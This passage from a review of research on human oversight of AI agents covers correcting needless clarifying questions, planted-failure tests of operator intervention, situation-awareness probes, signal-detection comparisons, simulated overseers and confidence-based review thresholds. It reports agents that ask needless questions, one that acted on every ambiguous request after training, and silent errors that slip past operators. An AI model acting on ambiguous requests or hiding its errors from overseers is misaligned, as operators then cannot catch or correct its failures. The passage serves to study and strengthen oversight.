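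Most of the models studied asked a needless question on 82–93% of clear requests, though Phi-4 did so on only 36%. These rates don't describe models in general, because the method needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, and only five of the 13 candidate model families qualified. The "interventions" came from a program that applied fixed rules, which human judges checked.

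Zavattari and colleagues looked for patterns in each model's internal activity that predicted whether it would ask or act. When they shifted the activity toward acting, between 72% and 100% of the needless questions turned into actions. A separate pattern showed whether the model internally represented the request as clear. In four of the five model families, it did, but the model asked anyway. An operator would naturally take such a question as a sign of confusion, and a developer might then try to improve the model's grasp of ambiguity, which would be the wrong fix for these four families.

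They then built a correction that applied only when a model had registered the request as clear but was about to ask a question anyway. In 200 test requests, half of them ambiguous, one small model's total failures fell from 86–95 to 16–24, and it still asked nearly all the questions it should have. Telling the same model not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of interventions in all three runs.

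Training the models on the corrections gave mixed results. With ordinary fine-tuning, one model stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 legitimate questions. Restricting the changes to a few of that model's layers avoided this, but the same restriction caused a much worse failure in another model. That model never asked again, and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests as well as all 100 clear ones. An operator who counted only needless questions would have found no fault with it. Zavattari and colleagues tried two rules for predicting which method would suit a model, and both failed.

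Fixing one fault required no training. In 45–67% of runs, three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked it again. The harness had not shown them their earlier question. When Zavattari and colleagues included it for two of the models, the repetition stopped.

Training on real operators' interventions would introduce another problem, because operators can correct only the failures they notice. Suppose an agent makes 60 visible errors and 40 silent ones, and its operator catches 50 of the visible errors and 10 of the silent ones. Training on those corrections might leave only 12 visible errors but remove none of the silent ones. If the operator then catches 10 visible errors and the same 10 silent ones, 32 errors get through instead of 40, but the operator's catch rate drops from 60% to 38% because most of the remaining errors are silent. Developers can reduce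 this bias by adding planted failures and errors found in later audits to the training data.

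## How to measure whether operators can intervene in time

Planted failures can test operators as well as train agents. The experiments described so far used different tasks, failures and measures, so their results can't show whether a plan preview, for example, helps operators more than a pause before an irreversible step. A fair comparison would test each of the four approaches on the same runs with similar operators, and measure how much harm the operators fail to prevent.

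### What to count

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The main outcome should therefore be the share of failing runs stopped before their harm becomes irreversible. Four other measures belong beside it:

- The share of sound runs stopped.
- The detection delay as a share of the intervention window. An operator who notices at minute 9 of a 12-minute window has used 75% of it.
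- The operator's effort, including minutes spent watching, the number of interruptions and any loss in their other work.
- Confidence when wrong, meaning how sure operators were that a failing run was sound.

A stop should count as a catch only if it comes after the error has begun. Otherwise, an operator who interrupted at random would get credit for catching errors that had not happened yet. If the agent misunderstood the request, the error begins with the plan, so rejecting that plan is a catch. Pausing a run to look at it and then letting it continue counts as operator effort, not as a stop.

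The average delay in catching failures can mislead because it leaves out failures nobody caught. Suppose operators catch five of ten failures, each after 20% of the window for intervening has passed. With a better display, they catch the same five just as quickly and three more after 70%. The average delay rises from 20% to about 39%, so the better display looks slower. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of all failures caught within a quarter, half and all of the window.

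Evaluators should record both when the operator notices a problem and when the agent actually stops. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, distinguishes cases where users saw a problem but had no time to act from those where they tried to stop the agent and failed. If an operator notices at minute 4 and tries to stop the agent, but it still finishes sending a queued batch of emails, a better display won't help.

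### Why easier measures are not enough

Developers already collect ratings and usage logs, which cost much less than an experiment. But a higher trust rating isn't always an improvement. If a new display raises operators' trust equally on sound and failing runs, they will probably intervene less often on both.

*GAUGE* (2026), which audits the use of language models as judges of other agents, points out that a judge can closely match people's satisfaction and still be a poor guide, because satisfaction may not track success. A user whose expense claim goes through without questions may be very satisfied, even if the agent claimed 48 euros instead of 84.

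Approval rates depend on both the quality of the agent's work and the quality of the operator's review, as the rejected plans in Claude Code showed. Clicks and opened traces show only that the operator was active. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that activity, confidence, or a correct final result alone is not enough to show effective oversight. The agent may have produced the correct result without the operator's help.

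### A test for all four approaches

The test could work as follows:

1. Build matched runs. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified version, and introducing one known change. One operator might see an agent read 84 euros correctly, while another sees the same agent read 48. The failing runs are then no harder than the sound ones, apart from the planted error.
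2. Plant errors where real ones occur. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors entered within the first 18% of the run, and the median gap between the error and the final failing output was 67% of the run. In an hour-long run, those medians correspond to an error at about minute 11 and a gap of about 40 minutes.
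3. Mark the intervention window. Harm can become irreversible long before the final output, for instance when the agent sends an email, so researchers need to identify that moment in each failing run.
4. Include silent and visible failures among a majority of sound runs, which serve as controls.
5. Make the sessions long and give operators other work. Sessions should last well beyond the half hour for which people can keep up close visual attention, with failures at random points. Paying operators for both jobs gives them a reason not to stare at the agent.
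6. Keep the purpose of the test from operators until afterward. Researchers can ask them to supervise the agent and finish their other work, without mentioning planted errors.
7. Assign operators to groups at random, and change one signal at a time.
8. Ask operators how confident they are in each result, but only after they can no longer change it. An earlier question might prompt them to check.

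Each group in the basic version represents one of the four views, and a baseline group shows what operators manage without any extra help:

| Group | What changes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; operators see the results and can open the trace |
| Plan preview | The agent shows its intended steps before it starts |
| Flag | The agent alerts the operator when it is unsure or off course |
| Pause | The agent waits before its first irreversible step |
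| Automated check | A separate model can block an action before it runs |

Later experiments could test reasons, forecasts and the order of steps in the same way, then try combinations.

The agent should continue from the planted error by itself, so that its later explanations and flags are genuine. If researchers wrote perfect flags by hand, they would be assuming that agents know when they are going wrong. If the agent repairs the error before the error does harm, the run no longer counts as failing.

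To treat the fourth view fairly, researchers should count the harm that either the automated check or a person prevents. They should also score the check alone on the same runs, as Gan and Gan (2026) recommend in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The difference between that score and the combined score shows what the operator adds. For the pause group, the share of failures stopped in time matters more than the relative delay, because a pause lengthens the window for intervening.

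Researchers could tell one extra group of operators to look for errors, a comparison that *Known Good, Known Bad* also includes. If operators catch 30% of failures without the instruction and 80% with it, they can understand the evidence but usually don't look for it. If they catch 30% either way, the evidence is probably too hard to find or interpret. Of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, so a planted error should usually leave some evidence for a careful operator to find.

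Testing at realistic failure rates takes many runs. If agents fail in 2% of runs, researchers need about 2,000 runs to get 40 failures, for example 40 operators with 50 runs each. At a 20% rate they need only 200 runs, but operators learn to expect trouble. One compromise is to test every signal at the higher rate, then repeat the baseline and the most promising signal at the lower one.

Researchers should also repeat the test after several months of ordinary use, including some sessions without the signal. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at clinics that introduced AI-assisted detection. Doctors then found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study can't show whether lost skill or some other change caused the decline, but a single test of new users would miss any such decline.

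### Probing what the operator knows

The stop rate doesn't show why an operator missed a failure. They may not have seen the bad step, may have misunderstood it, or may not have realized what it would lead to. Situation-awareness probes are factual questions that help separate these explanations. For an agent that is calculating prices and emailing them to customers, researchers could ask one question at each level:

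- Perception: which customers has the agent already emailed?
- Comprehension: why did it use last year's discount for some of them?
- Projection: what is the next thing it will do that you can't undo?

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which freezes the task and hides the displays while people answer questions about it. For *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers froze a flight simulation six times and asked 38 questions in total. Participants turned away from the instruments to write their answers, and their score was the number they got right.

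The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions while the task continues. People can usually look at the displays as they answer, so speed matters as well as accuracy. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises making SAGAT questions clear, relevant to the operator's task and easy to mark as right or wrong. It also notes that SAGAT detects differences better when the questions come at random times rather than at the end.

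Moens, Lydon and colleagues reviewed 14 systematic reviews that covered at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools (*Measuring Situation Awareness*, 2026). They found that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity and suggest it may be the best current practice, but they also found concerns about its usability. In the flight experiment, each freeze could last up to five minutes, so six freezes could take half an hour.

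Both methods can change the behavior they are meant to measure. A freeze gives the operator time to think and a reminder to pay attention. A question such as "Which seller is the agent using?" may lead the operator to notice that the seller is wrong. Freezing a software agent doesn't freeze the websites it uses or the people waiting for its emails, so researchers need a simulated environment.

SAGAT may also underrate an operator who doesn't remember a detail but knows where to find it. An operator who knows what the agent is doing may still not recognize that the action is wrong. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Researchers should therefore use probes in separate sessions to help explain the stop rates, not to replace them.

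### Comparing two agents

Suppose two agents each complete 40 failing and 160 sound runs. The numbers are invented, and operators get credit for stopping a failing run only if they do so in time:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Sound runs stopped | 8 of 160 (5%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| d′ | 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.90 | 0.67 − (−0.52) = 1.20 |

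B's operators catch more failures than A's because they are much more willing to stop any run, but they are worse at telling failing runs from sound ones. Three in four of the runs that A's operators stopped were failing, compared with fewer than two in five for B's.

Because late stops count as misses here, d′ depends on how quickly operators act as well as how well they recognize failures. Researchers should also calculate d′ with late stops counted as hits. If A's d′ then rose to 2.5, its operators would be recognizing many failures but running out of time to stop them, and a pause might help them more than a clearer display.

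A's operators miss 16 failures and stop 8 sound runs, while B's miss 10 and stop 48. Choosing B therefore prevents 6 more failures but causes 40 more needless stops. For a developer who had to choose between the agents as they are, B would be the better choice if a missed failure did more than 40 / 6, or about 6.7, times as much harm as a needless stop.

If failures are rarer, that ratio rises. For a failure rate b, and with the same hit and false-alarm rates, B is better when

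0.15 × b × cost of a miss > 0.25 × (1 − b) × cost of a needless stop

The table shows the total cost of misses and needless stops per 200 runs if each needless stop costs 5 minutes:

| Share of runs that fail | Cost of a miss | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 minutes | 360 minutes | 440 minutes |
| 20% | 200 minutes | 3,240 minutes | 2,240 minutes |
| 2% | 200 minutes | 369 minutes | 494 minutes |

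Agent A is better when mistakes are easy to repair, and agent B is better when they are harmful and common. At a 2% failure rate, B is better only if a miss is more than about 82 times as harmful as a needless stop. A test in which one run in five fails could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong agent for everyday use.

The developer may also be able to change the operators' bias. If A's operators stopped runs more readily but kept the same d′, they could catch 75% of failures while stopping about 11% of sound runs, which is 18 sound runs instead of B's 48. Gan and Gan propose a similar trade for times when an automated check breaks down. In one example, reviewers who catch 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 79% at a 20% rate. Such predictions assume that the evidence is equally variable in failing and sound runs, and researchers should check this before relying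 on them.

Two hundred runs per agent is also a small test. The standard formula for the uncertainty of d′ gives the 0.70 gap between the agents a 95% confidence interval from almost 0 to about 1.4. The real uncertainty would be greater if each operator supervised several runs, because one careless person could account for many of the misses. Gan and Gan calculate that, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, increasing the sound cases from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error from about 0.25 to 0.16. Extra sound runs take less work to prepare than planted failures.

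### Simulated overseers

Developers change their agents often and can't hire dozens of operators to test every version, so they may want to simulate operators with software. Zavattari and colleagues used a rule-based program to simulate an overseer with limited attention. An independent annotator judged that their correction had reduced interventions by 81% in a sample of runs, close to the program's figure of 87%.

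That comparison checks whether the program and a person agree about what needs correcting, but not whether a busy person would have noticed it. Zavattari and colleagues did not directly validate the simulated attention and trust against human behavior. In one set of runs, the estimated reduction in the overseer's workload ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the simulation's random choices.

A language model standing in for a human operator may rely on an AI much more or much less than people do. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared language models with 50 people from an earlier study, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. When the AI sounded unsure about college mathematics, people relied on it 15% of the time. The small model Phi-3.5, playing the user, did so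 83% of the time, while another small model never relied on the AI on any question.

Even the best stand-in's rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how much reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. The models were all fairly small or old, so current ones may do better, but a developer would need to show that they do. In the tutoring experiment by Teo and colleagues, models interrupted earlier and more often than people, so using models in place of operators could make an agent seem much easier to supervise than it is.

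Researchers can check a simulated overseer by giving it and a group of people the same runs, then comparing the failures they catch, their false alarms and their delays. They should compare how these results change between displays as well as the overall rates. If people catch 50% of failures with an old display and 65% with a new one, a simulated overseer that catches 90% with both is no use for choosing between the displays.

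Two groups of people would also differ somewhat by chance, and that difference can serve as the standard for a stand-in. Wang and Hu estimate that if the human study were repeated, the differences between subjects would be off by about 3.5 points. A stand-in should come about that close on displays its designers didn't use to adjust it, and they should repeat the check when the agent or the stand-in changes. Until it passes, researchers can still use it to find broken controls or planted errors that leave no evidence.

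### How much review an agent needs

Zavattari and colleagues measured their simulated overseer's effort with a simple formula:

burden = (runs watched + 2 × interventions) / all runs

With one model, the overseer watched 61 of 200 runs and intervened in 10. Counting each intervention as two, the burden was (61 + 20) / 200, or about 0.41. Training cut the model's failures by 64%, from 28 to 10, but cut the burden by only 28%, to 0.29, because most of the effort had gone into watching and the overseer's trust recovered slowly. A low burden is good only if few failures get through, because the formula doesn't count failures in runs that nobody watched. An overseer who ignored every run would have a burden of zero.

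Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, address this by fixing a target for reliability and measuring how much human review an agent needs to reach it. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence rating. Their system, READY, accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a person. Its reliability is

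share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold using half the questions and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified for a 76% target only if its estimated reliability exceeded 76% by enough to allow for sampling error.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
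| AUROC of confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Answers sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Readers can calculate the accuracy of accepted answers from the other published figures. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, people would have to review 392 of GPT-5.4's answers and 296 of Sonnet 5's.

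The amount of review also depends on which thresholds are available. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. This was because the nearest usable threshold for Qwen gave much higher reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents across a range of targets.

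The larger weakness is that nobody reviewed the answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the reviewed cases would end with the right answer. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if the figure were as low as 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it were as low as 67.7%. If reviewers approved everything, the system would be no more accurate than the agent alone, and neither agent would be expected to reach the target.

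READY's results also concern finished answers, which a person can review before they take effect. Researchers can replay those answers with a different threshold because the review doesn't affect what the agent has already done. When people intervene during a run, each intervention changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues note that every oversight policy therefore needs its own runs or a suitable simulation. A test with planted failures could measure both the success rate that READY assumes and the share of interventions that come in time.
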